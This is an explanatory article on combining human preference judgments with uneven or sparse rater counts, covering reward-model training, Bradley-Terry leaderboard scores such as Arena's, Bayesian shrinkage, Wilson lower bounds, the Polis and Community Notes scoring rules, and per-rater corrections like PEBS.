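# Handling uneven and sparse rater counts when aggregating human preference data

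## Why some items get many ratings and others few

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question in many ways, and nobody has written a rule that picks out the good answers. So developers show answers to people and ask which they like. The records of these judgments are called human preference data. Developers use them to train models, and public websites use them to rank models.

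Both uses require combining many judgments into one score for each item. An item is whatever the raters judge, whether a single response, a pair of responses or a whole model, and a rater is anyone who gives a judgment, paid or not. An item's rating count is the number of judgments it has received, which can be one or seventy thousand. Scores based on such different counts deserve very different amounts of trust, even though they look the same in a spreadsheet.

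### From judgments to scores

Training on preference data usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. Then they collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward responses that score well. The raters' judgments reach the language model only through these scores, so a mistake in how developers combined the judgments can affect what the language model learns. AI systems now provide some of the judgments at far lower cost, though Lambert notes that the leading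 labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

A judgment can be a rating or a comparison. A rating grades one item on its own, with a thumbs up or a mark from 1 to 5. A comparison records which of two items a rater prefers. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any ratings as side information.

Comparisons produce wins and losses, and turning those into scores takes a statistical model. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 one by Bradley and Terry. It gives each item *i* a strength $s_i$ and sets the chance of winning by

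$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

Two items of equal strength each win half the time. An item one unit stronger than its opponent wins 73% of the time, and an item two units stronger wins 88%. The win probability depends only on the difference in strength, so adding 5 to every strength leaves it unchanged, and analysts have to set the zero point by convention. They usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

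A reward model uses the same formula, but a neural network computes each response's strength from its text. Storing a separate strength for each response would be pointless because most responses are one-off texts. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response the rater chose. If the network puts the chosen response two units above the other, the penalty is 0.13; if it puts it two units below, the penalty is 2.13. Low counts are somewhat less of a problem for a reward model than for a leaderboard that treats each model as a separate entry, because the network can apply what it learned from one response to similar ones.

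The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It reports the strengths on a scale like that of Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. A difference of 1 in *s* equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, points on Arena's scale.

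| Gap in strength *s* | Gap in Elo-style points | Chance that the stronger item wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7 | 51% |
| 0.58 | 100 | 64% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2.30 | 400 | 91% (ten to one) |

The top row is a real case from the text leaderboard of Arena (2026). On 22 November 2026, the leading model was 7 points above the runner-up, which means it would win 51 of every 100 votes between the two when their answers are equal in style. Even small gaps like this get attention. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses Arena, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June.

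### Uneven across items, raters and groups

Preference data can be uneven in the number of judgments per item, the number of judgments per rater, and the number of raters per social group. These problems have different causes, and a dataset can do well on one and very badly on another, but people often call them all "sparse data".

A pair of responses in training data typically gets only one rating, because ratings cost money. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, acknowledges that a single contractor labelled most comparisons "for cost reasons". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of each annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, and fewer than twenty trained annotators took about nine months to do the work. A second label on every pair would have doubled the labelling cost without covering any new prompts. Coverage was also the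 reason for single labels in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), which collected judgments of replies to people's vaccine concerns. It used one judgment per training response "to maximize diversity", but three per test response, where the researchers needed to know the right answer.

Collecting one label per pair is still considered normal. One experiment in *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four judgments for each of its 10,461 pairs, but kept only one at random to imitate typical practice. Collecting single labels is a defensible way to spend a fixed budget, but it hides disagreement. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If raters judge independently, that rate means a single label differs from the majority view at least about 16% of the time.

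When members of the public choose what to judge, the number of ratings an item gets depends on its visibility rather than on budget. People can upvote only the posts they see, and on a site that sorts by votes, each upvote makes a post easier to see, so votes concentrate at the top of the page. The effect was milder in *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project in which volunteers labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment and emotion, and tasks later in the sequence received fewer labels. The project did not study AI outputs, but a late place in a queue can leave any kind of item with few judgments.

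On leaderboards, vote counts differ mainly because models arrive and retire at different times. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models almost daily in October, and each starts with few votes. Older models stop collecting votes when Arena retires them, for instance after a newer version comes out. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allows it to show new and leading models more often than others. As a result, the top two models in the September rankings were two points apart but had 27,189 and 72,099 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up by the Chinese news site IT之家. Votes are spread even more unevenly across pairs of models. The November leaderboard held 427 models, which makes 90,951 possible pairs, and a model that Arena retired in 2024 can never be compared directly with one that arrived in 2026. Even among pairs that are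 compared, some appear far more often than others, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out.

The number of judgments per rater varies widely, mostly because people may give as many as they like. Arena, for example, sets no limit. The 1,260,967 Arena votes that Chen et al. studied came from 398,059 voter identifiers, an average of about three votes each, but the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. (Each identifier stands for a network address, so a busy one could represent many people in the same office.) Paid work can be just as uneven. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, at an early stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers continued working with a list of workers drawn from that group and gave every comparison equal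 weight in training. All of a worker's judgments reflect one person's opinions, so if one of those workers prefers long answers, that preference enters the data thousands of times.

Companies now also collect comparisons from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users know their own questions better than any hired annotator does, but that nobody checks whether they read both answers before choosing, and some will give far more ratings than others.

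Some groups have few raters because of how raters are recruited. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, most of them English speakers. On a panel of 40, a group that makes up 5% of the population has two members even if recruitment is perfectly proportional, so the data on that group reflect only those two people's preferences. Collecting ten times as many judgments from the same panel would not add anyone from that group. Convenience narrows the pool further. The Anthropic researchers invited only US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, because an international pool had seemed to give worse data. They say they relied on spot checks and did not study this systematically.

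Thin representation would do little harm if everyone wanted the same things. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) notes that standard RLHF assumes this, and shows that the assumption can fail badly. The study pooled the preferences of eight simulated users by majority vote and measured how often each user agreed with the pooled labels. The best-served user agreed 93% of the time and the worst-served 33%, which is worse than a coin toss. Because the users were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how common such people are, but it does show that a majority vote can override most of one person's preferences.

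### What a small count does to a score

Suppose 3 of 3 raters approve response A, and 80 of 100 approve response B. A has the higher raw approval rate, 100% to 80%. Few people would trust that ranking, but it is hard to say what the right one is.

The trouble is sampling error, the gap between the approval rate among the people who happened to judge a response and the rate one would find by asking everybody. If the true rate is *p* and *n* independent raters judge, the typical size of this gap (the standard error) is

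$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For B this comes to about 4 percentage points, so B's true rate very probably lies between 72% and 88%. The formula doesn't work for A, because an observed rate of 100% gives an error of zero. A wide range of true rates could have produced A's three approvals. A response that pleases 80% of people gets 3 out of 3 about half the time, one that pleases 60% does so 22% of the time, and one that pleases only 37% still does so 5% of the time. Three votes are too few to tell whether A is better than B or much worse.

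With many items the problem stops being a matter of bad luck. Take 1,000 responses that each please exactly 60% of people, and let 3 people rate half of them and 100 people rate the other half. No response is better than any other. In the half with 3 raters, the chance of a perfect score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, so the 500 responses should come out roughly like this:

| Approvals out of 3 | Raw score | Expected number of responses |
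|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 108 |
| 2 | 67% | 216 |
| 1 | 33% | 144 |
| 0 | 0% | 32 |

In the half with 100 raters, the standard error is 5 points. Nearly all of those responses score between 50% and 70%, and on average fewer than one of the 500 reaches 75%. If someone sorts the full list by raw score and keeps the top 100, all of them will therefore come from the thinly rated half. Each will have a score of 100%, although only 60% of people would like it. The bottom of the list fills up in the same way, with thinly rated responses that were unlucky in their raters. Real responses differ in quality, which weakens the effect, but when counts are very uneven, the top and bottom of a raw ranking still tend to collect the items with the fewest ratings.

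Every pipeline that combines judgments has to decide, if only by default, how to treat items with few ratings. It can trust the raw score, as the standard reward-model loss does when it counts a pair's only label at full weight. It can pull the score toward a typical value until more judgments come in, which statisticians call shrinkage. It can also drop the item. To measure disagreement in a dataset where most comparisons had a single labeler, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) kept only the small subset with two or more. This is safe for the pairs that are kept, but they may not resemble the pairs that were dropped.

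A project can also collect more ratings per item. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced a reward model for generated images, had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in the main part of its dataset, then trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Few projects can afford this many raters, because sampling error falls only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. At the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, one judgment on each of 100,000 pairs costs between $10,000 and $70,000, and a hundred judgments on each would cost between $1 million and $7 million.

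## Estimating an item's quality from few ratings

Researchers who can't afford more ratings can still learn more about an item from other items' ratings. If most responses in a dataset please about 60% of people, a response with three approvals out of three is probably fairly good but happened to get raters who liked it. Shrinkage expresses this reasoning as a formula.

### Approval rates

The calculation starts from a prior, the distribution of true approval rates that an analyst assumes before looking at an item's own ratings. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density at a rate *p* is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *k* of *n* raters approve, the probability of that result is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives $p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1}$. This is another Beta distribution, and its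 mean is the shrunken estimate:

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

In effect, the analyst adds *a* imaginary approvals and *b* imaginary disapprovals, called pseudo-counts, to every item's record. Their total, *a* + *b*, is the strength of the prior. Ten pseudo-counts outweigh the data for an item with three real ratings but hardly affect the estimate for an item with a thousand.

With a prior mean of 0.6 and a strength of 10 (*a* = 6, *b* = 4), the earlier responses A (3 of 3) and B (80 of 100) score 9/13, or 0.69, and 86/110, or 0.78. With this prior mean, B ranks above A only if the strength exceeds about 3.2. At a strength of 2, for example, A would lead by 0.84 to 0.80.

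The ranking also depends on the prior mean, *m*. B overtakes A once the prior's strength exceeds 60/(77 − 97*m*), which is 2.1 when *m* is 0.5 and 14 when *m* is 0.75. If the typical response pleases 80% of people, A stays ahead at any strength, because B is then typical and A's ratings are some evidence that it is better.

The 103 ratings alone can't settle which response is better, so the ranking depends on the prior. The rest of the dataset contains evidence about how much true approval rates vary between responses, which can guide the choice of prior. Under a Beta prior with mean *m* and strength *a* + *b*, the variance of these rates is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*a* + *b* + 1). With a mean of 0.6, a strength of 10 gives a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and a strength of 3.2 gives about 24 points. B should therefore rank higher if the standard deviation is below about 24 points.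 Even then the ranking is uncertain, since a prior of strength 10 still leaves about a 26% chance that A is truly better.

### Numeric scores and reliability

Marks from 1 to 5 need a different model but lead to the same kind of formula. Suppose the items' true averages follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *t*², and the ratings of any one item scatter around its true average with variance *s*². (This *s* has nothing to do with Bradley-Terry strengths.) An average of *n* ratings, $\bar{y}$, then has a sampling variance of *s*²/*n*. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, give the estimate for this model, which weights $\bar{y}$ and *μ* by the inverse of their variances. Rearranged, it is

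$$w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}$$

If *t* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, the weight on an item's own average is 0.2 for one rating, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. In a dataset with a mean of 3.5, a response with a single rating of 5 is estimated at 3.8. Four ratings of 5 raise the estimate to 4.25, and sixteen raise it to 4.7.

The weight can also be written as *n*/(*n* + *s*²/*t*²). The ratio *s*²/*t*² therefore corresponds to *a* + *b* for approval rates. It is the number of ratings at which an item's own average and the general mean get equal weight.

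Psychologists know the same weight as reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that comes from real differences between items. For a single rating, reliability is *r* = *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), which is also the correlation to expect between two raters who judge the same items. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings:

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{n t^2}{s^2 + n t^2} = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}$$

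The middle step substitutes the definition of *r* and cancels *t*² + *s*², which leaves *w*. So an analyst who knows how well raters agree also knows how much to shrink. For example, InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time. For a choice between two responses in random order, that implies a correlation of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. One label has a reliability of 0.46, an average of three has 0.72, and an average of ten has 0.89.

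### Getting the prior from the data

Empirical Bayes estimates *μ*, *s*² and *t*² from the whole dataset. The overall average gives *μ*, and disagreement among ratings of the same item gives *s*². Raw item averages differ from one another both because the items really differ and because of sampling error, so subtracting the second part leaves an estimate of the first:

$$t^2 \approx \text{variance of the raw averages} - \text{average of } s^2/n$$

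Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, which applies this method to differences between raters, sets *t*² to zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative number.

The 1,000 responses that each please exactly 60% of people make a good test. Among the 500 with three raters, the raw scores have a variance of about 0.08. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 3, which is also 0.08. The estimate of *t*² is therefore about zero, so each response's own score gets almost no weight and every response is scored at about 60%. A fixed prior of strength 10 would have done worse, because responses that happened to please all three of their raters would still have scored 69% and taken most of the top places.

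The estimate of *t*² doesn't have to be very accurate. Using a weight *w* instead of the best weight *w*\* raises the expected squared error by (*w* − *w*\*)²(*t*² + *s*²/*n*). In the example with *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a raw average of four ratings has an expected squared error of 0.25, and the best shrunken estimate has 0.125. Overestimating *t*² by a factor of two gives 0.139, which keeps most of the gain.

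When every item has exactly one rating, the raw scores have a variance of *t*² + *s*², and the two terms can't be estimated separately from the data. Training pairs usually have only one label each, and the remedy is to collect second labels on a random sample of them. Shrinkage also can't change the order of items with the same rating count and the same prior, since it pulls them all toward the prior mean by the same proportion.

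Shrinkage can be justified even without believing the prior. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for three or more normally distributed averages with equal and known sampling variance, a shrunken estimate has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave the best-known illustration in 1975, using 18 baseball players' first 45 at-bats of a season to predict their batting averages for the rest of it. The shrunken averages had less than a third of the total squared error of the raw ones. The theorem covers only the total error, so the shrunken estimate for an unusually good item can still be less accurate than its raw average.

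### Lower bounds and minimum counts

Websites faced the same problem with products and comments long before people rated chatbots. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, first discusses sites that rank items by subtracting negative ratings from positive ones. This method ranks an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings above one with 600 positive and 400 negative, although 55% of raters liked the first and 60% liked the second. It mostly favours items that more people have seen. Sorting by the raw average instead favours items with very few ratings.

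Miller's solution is to sort by the lower end of a confidence interval, using a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With $\hat{p} = k/n$, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the Wilson lower bound is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Unlike the simple standard error, this works for a perfect record. Adding a response C, which 18 of 20 raters approved, shows how much the choice of rule can matter:

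| Rule | A: 3 of 3 | C: 18 of 20 | B: 80 of 100 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw approval rate | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A, C, B |
| Shrinkage, prior mean 0.5, strength 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 | C, A, B |
| Shrinkage, prior mean 0.6, strength 10 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 | C, B, A |
| Wilson lower bound | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.71 | B, C, A |
| Raw rate, minimum of 10 ratings | not listed | 0.90 | 0.80 | C, B |

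The Wilson bound and shrinkage differ most in how they score items with few ratings. As the number of ratings falls to zero, a shrunken estimate approaches the average item's score, while the Wilson bound approaches zero. Ranking by the Wilson bound therefore helps keep bad items from reaching the top on thin evidence, but it also ranks some good items too low. For example, under the prior of strength 10, C is more likely than not to be better than B, yet the Wilson bound ranks C lower.

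Shrinkage treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, and if the prior is right it has the smallest average squared error. It is therefore the better choice when the scores go into further calculations. A lower bound makes more sense when someone will act on the top item and picking a bad item would do more harm than missing a good one. Miller later came to prefer a Bayesian approach because it was more flexible (*Bayesian Average Ratings*, 2012). *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* (Miller, 2014) combines shrinkage with a lower bound, ranking items by the lower end of a Bayesian interval.

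The simplest rule is to require a minimum number of ratings. This keeps out the noisiest scores and is easy to explain, but it takes the score of every item that meets the minimum at face value. With a minimum of five, a response that 60% of people like still has an 8% chance of entering the list with a perfect score. The rule also discards the information in the ratings of items that have four or fewer.

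Leaderboards often combine several of these rules. For example, TTS Arena ranks text-to-speech systems by listeners' votes. According to its *Ranking*, it sorts systems by the lower end of the interval around each one's Bradley-Terry rating, so that a few lucky wins can't put a newcomer first. A system needs 100 votes to appear, and the site marks it "Preliminary" until it has 300. The fit also pulls ratings slightly toward the average, which keeps a system that has won all its comparisons from getting an infinite rating.

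### Polis and Community Notes

Polis is an online platform where people write short comments on a public question and vote on each other's comments. It groups participants who vote alike, then looks for comments that every group supports. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the score used for this, also known as group-aware consensus. For each group, Polis can add 1 to the number of people who agreed with a comment, add 2 to the number who voted on it, and divide the first sum by the second. It then multiplies the results across groups.

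Those pseudo-counts amount to a Beta prior with a mean of 1/2 and a strength of 2. They prevent division by zero and treat a group that hasn't voted as evenly split, but they do little to steady the score of a very small group. Suppose 90 of 100 people in a large group agree with a comment and nobody in a second group has voted. The comment scores 0.89 × 0.50, or 0.45. One agreeing vote from the second group raises that to 0.59, and one disagreeing vote lowers it to 0.30. A comment that 75 of 100 people agree with in each group scores 0.56, so a single vote can lift the first comment above it. A stronger prior would prevent this, but it would also reduce the influence of small groups, and the project's goal is to let even one small group block a comment by opposing it together.

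Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), uses a more elaborate form of shrinkage. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are, from 0 to 1. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

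Here *μ* is the general level of ratings and $i_u$ is the user's leniency. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite ways. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's score. X shows a note publicly if its score is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if its score is −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between, or with fewer than five ratings, "need more ratings".

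The fitting procedure chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept (*μ*, $i_u$ and $i_n$) and 0.03 times each squared viewpoint value. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports the same intercept penalty, still five times the other one. As Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, such a penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. If the other values stay fixed, a note's score is

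$$i_n = \frac{\text{sum of adjusted ratings}}{n + 0.15}$$

where an adjusted rating is what remains after subtracting the other three terms. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, who refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, note that this fixed penalty pulls notes with few ratings harder toward zero. But the direct pull is slight, because the prior's strength is only 0.15 of a rating. At five ratings it removes about 3% of the score.

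The viewpoint term can lower a note's score much more. Suppose a note gets six ratings, all "helpful", from users whom the model expected to give 0.5 on average. If three of them have a viewpoint of +0.5 and three have −0.5, the note scores 0.49, and X publishes it. If all six have +0.5, the penalties lead the model to attribute the ratings to the note's appeal to that side, and the note scores only 0.22. A thousand ratings from the same side would still leave it at 0.22. Notes with few ratings stay near zero partly because they have few, but a lack of variety among the raters can keep a note's score low however many ratings it gets.

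Wojcik and colleagues chose a heavy intercept penalty because they thought publishing a bad note would do more harm than failing to publish a good one. In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a raw 84% supermajority. The algorithm also accounted for viewpoints, so the result doesn't show how much shrinkage alone contributed. This caution can also keep helpful notes from being published. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of them.

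### Where the assumptions fail

Pulling every item toward one mean assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests one is better than another. Usually the analyst does know something, perhaps which model wrote each response, or that answers to medical questions get lower marks than jokes. *Bayesian Ranking for Rated Items* (2017) gives the example of books by unknown authors, most of which are bad, so their prior should contain very few imaginary five-star ratings.

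A natural alternative is to centre the prior on the mean of the item's subgroup. If responses from one model average 0.8 and those from another average 0.5, then with a prior strength of 10, three approvals out of three give a score of 0.85 for the first model and 0.62 for the second. This improves accuracy on average if the subgroups really differ. But two responses with identical ratings then get different scores because of where they came from, which is hard to defend in a public contest, though easy to accept in an internal estimate. If a subgroup has few ratings, its own mean needs to be shrunk toward the overall mean.

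The formulas also assume that the number of ratings carries no information about quality, but it often does when people choose what to judge. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* points out that if many people read a post and few upvote it, the lack of upvotes is evidence against it. The number of readers would be a better denominator. On Arena, which may show leading models more often, a high count can be a sign of strength. An analyst could let the prior mean depend on the count, but this is risky if the count reflects the site's earlier rankings, because items the site once ranked highly would then get a higher score as a result.

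A prior holds back new and niche items the most. With a prior mean of 0.6 and a strength of 10, a response that pleases 90% of people needs about 16 ratings before its expected score passes B's 0.78. If a site shows only high-scoring items, the response may never get those ratings. Community Notes in small languages offer some evidence of this problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When the number of ratings per note is held constant, the Greek figure rises to 11.68%, so the shortage of ratings accounts for the gap. Collecting more ratings for those notes is a better remedy than weakening the prior, which would publish more notes on less evidence. A site can stay cautious about what it recommends and still send its next raters to the items whose quality is least certain.

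Gelman and Price describe a problem that remains even when every assumption holds. Raw averages vary more than the true values, with a variance of *t*²/*w*, and shrunken estimates vary less, with a variance of *wt*². An item with few ratings has a small *w*, so its raw score is often extreme and its shrunken score almost never is. A list of the highest raw scores will therefore contain too many items with few ratings, and a list of the highest shrunken scores will contain too many heavily rated items.

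In a simulation of cancer rates for US counties, the true rates had no connection with population, and the average county had 80,000 people. The top 10% of counties by raw rate averaged 16,000 people, while the top 10% by shrunken rate averaged 190,000. Adding predictors such as demographics can reduce the shrunken rates' bias toward large counties but doesn't remove it. Similarly, in preference data, a list of the best responses by shrunken score will underrepresent good responses that few people rated. This problem is separate from the winner's curse, in which the top items' scores are too high.

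Ranking items by the posterior probability that their true value exceeds some threshold doesn't avoid the problem either, because the ranking depends on the threshold. Under the prior of strength 10, B has about a one-in-three chance of a true approval rate above 80%, and A has about one in five. At a threshold of 90%, A ranks first, with a chance of 2.6% compared with less than 0.1% for B. Gelman and Price found a threshold that nearly removed the effect of sample size in their data on radon levels in homes, but it had no substantive meaning and would change with the dataset.

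For exploring data, Gelman and Price recommend drawing a random value for each item from its posterior distribution, ranking the items by those values, and repeating this several times. If the model is right, an item's chance of reaching the top 10% in any one ranking doesn't depend on its rating count. An item that reaches the top 10% in nearly every ranking is probably among the best, and one that does so in a third of them needs more ratings. Most readers would find a set of different rankings confusing, but Gelman and Price knew of no satisfactory way to put the same information into a single map.

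## Raters who differ in scale, reliability and number of judgments

The formulas for items treat ratings as random draws around an item's true average, but each rating also depends on the rater's habits. Some people rate generously, some rarely use the ends of the scale, and some click without reading. Most of these habits cancel out when fifty people judge a response, but a score from a single rater reflects all of that person's habits.

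In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100, Raj found that raters' baselines (the scores they would give to the same typical response) had a standard deviation of about 11 points. A score from one rater is therefore typically off by about 11 points from baseline differences alone. Averaging four raters reduces this error to about 5 points, and averaging 25 reduces it to about 2. More ratings from the same person would not reduce it.

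### Counting judgments or counting raters

Reward model training and Bradley-Terry fitting both add up one penalty per judgment, so a rater who gives 500 judgments has 100 times the influence of one who gives 5. Suppose one rater gives 500 judgments and 100 others give 5 each. The first prefers the longer response 90% of the time, and the others don't care about length. If every judgment counts equally, the longer response wins 70% of the time. If every rater counts equally, each of the first rater's judgments gets a hundredth of the weight of anyone else's, and the longer response wins 50.4% of the time.

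Whether to weight judgments equally or raters equally depends on how much raters differ. Suppose the counts stay the same, but each rater's chance of preferring the longer response varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An estimate of the population's average preference then has a standard error of 7.7 points with equal weight per judgment and 2.6 points with equal weight per rater. If all raters had the same taste, weighting judgments equally would be slightly better, with a standard error of 1.6 points against 2.2, because it makes full use of the busy rater's data.

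The most precise weighting lies in between. If raters' true rates have variance *t*² and a single judgment by one rater has variance *s*², the best total weight for a rater with *n* judgments is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t^2 + s^2/n}$$

This weight rises with *n* but levels off at 1/*t*², because beyond some point more judgments only measure one person's views more precisely. In the example, the busy rater should get about three times the influence of each other rater.

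Giving each rater the same total weight estimates what the average rater wants. A company that cares about the average use of its product might prefer to weight each judgment equally, because heavy users account for more of that use. Weighting raters equally also gives extra influence to anyone who can vote under several names.

### Correcting for how raters use the scale

Reweighting changes how much each rater counts but leaves strict raters strict. Psychologists correct for strictness with the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits to marks from 1 to 5 for summaries. For item *i*, rater *r* and quality dimension *d* (fluency, for example), the model is

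$$\log \frac{P(\text{mark } c+1)}{P(\text{mark } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here *θ* is the item's quality, *ρ* the rater's severity, *δ* the difficulty of scoring well on that dimension, and *τ* the difficulty of moving up from mark *c*. One extra unit of severity multiplies the odds of each higher mark by 0.37. AI raters need such corrections too. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models differed from human raters in both severity and use of the scale.

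A Rasch model can tell a strict rater from one who got bad items only if the raters are linked by common items, either directly or through other raters. Most preference data has one rater per item. Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), avoids this problem by using a reward model to estimate each item's quality.

Raj first trained one reward model on the pooled PRISM preferences. PEBS then fits a straight line for each rater *j*, from the model's reward *R* to the score *y* that the rater gave:

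$$y = \alpha_j R + \beta_j + \text{error}$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points by which the rater's score rises per unit of reward, and the offset $\beta_j$ is the rater's baseline. Next, PEBS works out how uncertain the line is. If the errors have variance *σ*² and the rater has given *n* scores, the sampling variances are

$$V(\hat\alpha_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}_j(R)}, \qquad V(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

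where $\mathrm{Var}_j(R)$ is the variance of the rewards among the responses this rater scored, and the offset is the rater's predicted score at their average reward. A slope is hard to estimate if those responses all have similar rewards.

PEBS then estimates *τ*², the true variance of slopes between raters, by the same subtraction that gives the variance between items. It shrinks each rater's slope toward the population's slope, an average that gives more weight to precisely estimated slopes. The rater's own slope gets the weight $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V(\hat\alpha_j))$. PEBS shrinks offsets in the same way. In PRISM, *σ* was about 23.5 points and the variance between offsets was about 116, so a rater's own offset gets a weight of 0.56 with six scores and 0.97 with 144. Slopes are less certain, and the lowest weight on a rater's own slope was about 0.2.

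Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by hiding some of each rater's scores and predicting them:

| Correction of the model's reward | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| No per-rater or common line | 27.13 |
| One common line | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A shrunken line for each rater | 23.33 |

The shrunken lines reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the common line. Most of that came from giving raters their own lines, and shrinkage added the last 0.4 points. Shrinkage matters more for raters with few scores. Shrunken lines beat the common line from five scores per rater onward, whereas unshrunken lines needed about 20 to match it. At around three scores, even the shrunken lines did worse than the common line, so Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five scores.

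The improvement was smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.88% when the hidden scores came from a conversation that the fit had not used. For 28% of raters, PEBS predicted scores less accurately than the common line did. Pulling estimates toward the average does the most harm for raters who really are unusual but have given few scores.

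Offsets account for most of the gain. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset gain appeared even after Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. On PRISM, PEBS therefore mainly estimates how generously each person rates. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender had a clear relation to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance, so demographic data could not replace these estimates.

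### Where PEBS worked and where it failed

PEBS also reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Using offsets or slopes alone made those predictions worse, but combining them helped. The gain was 1.21% for authors in OASST2, an open collection of assistant conversations. On MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale, a formula for forecasting the gain predicted 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the gap to the method's assumption of normal distributions, which fit such coarse data badly.

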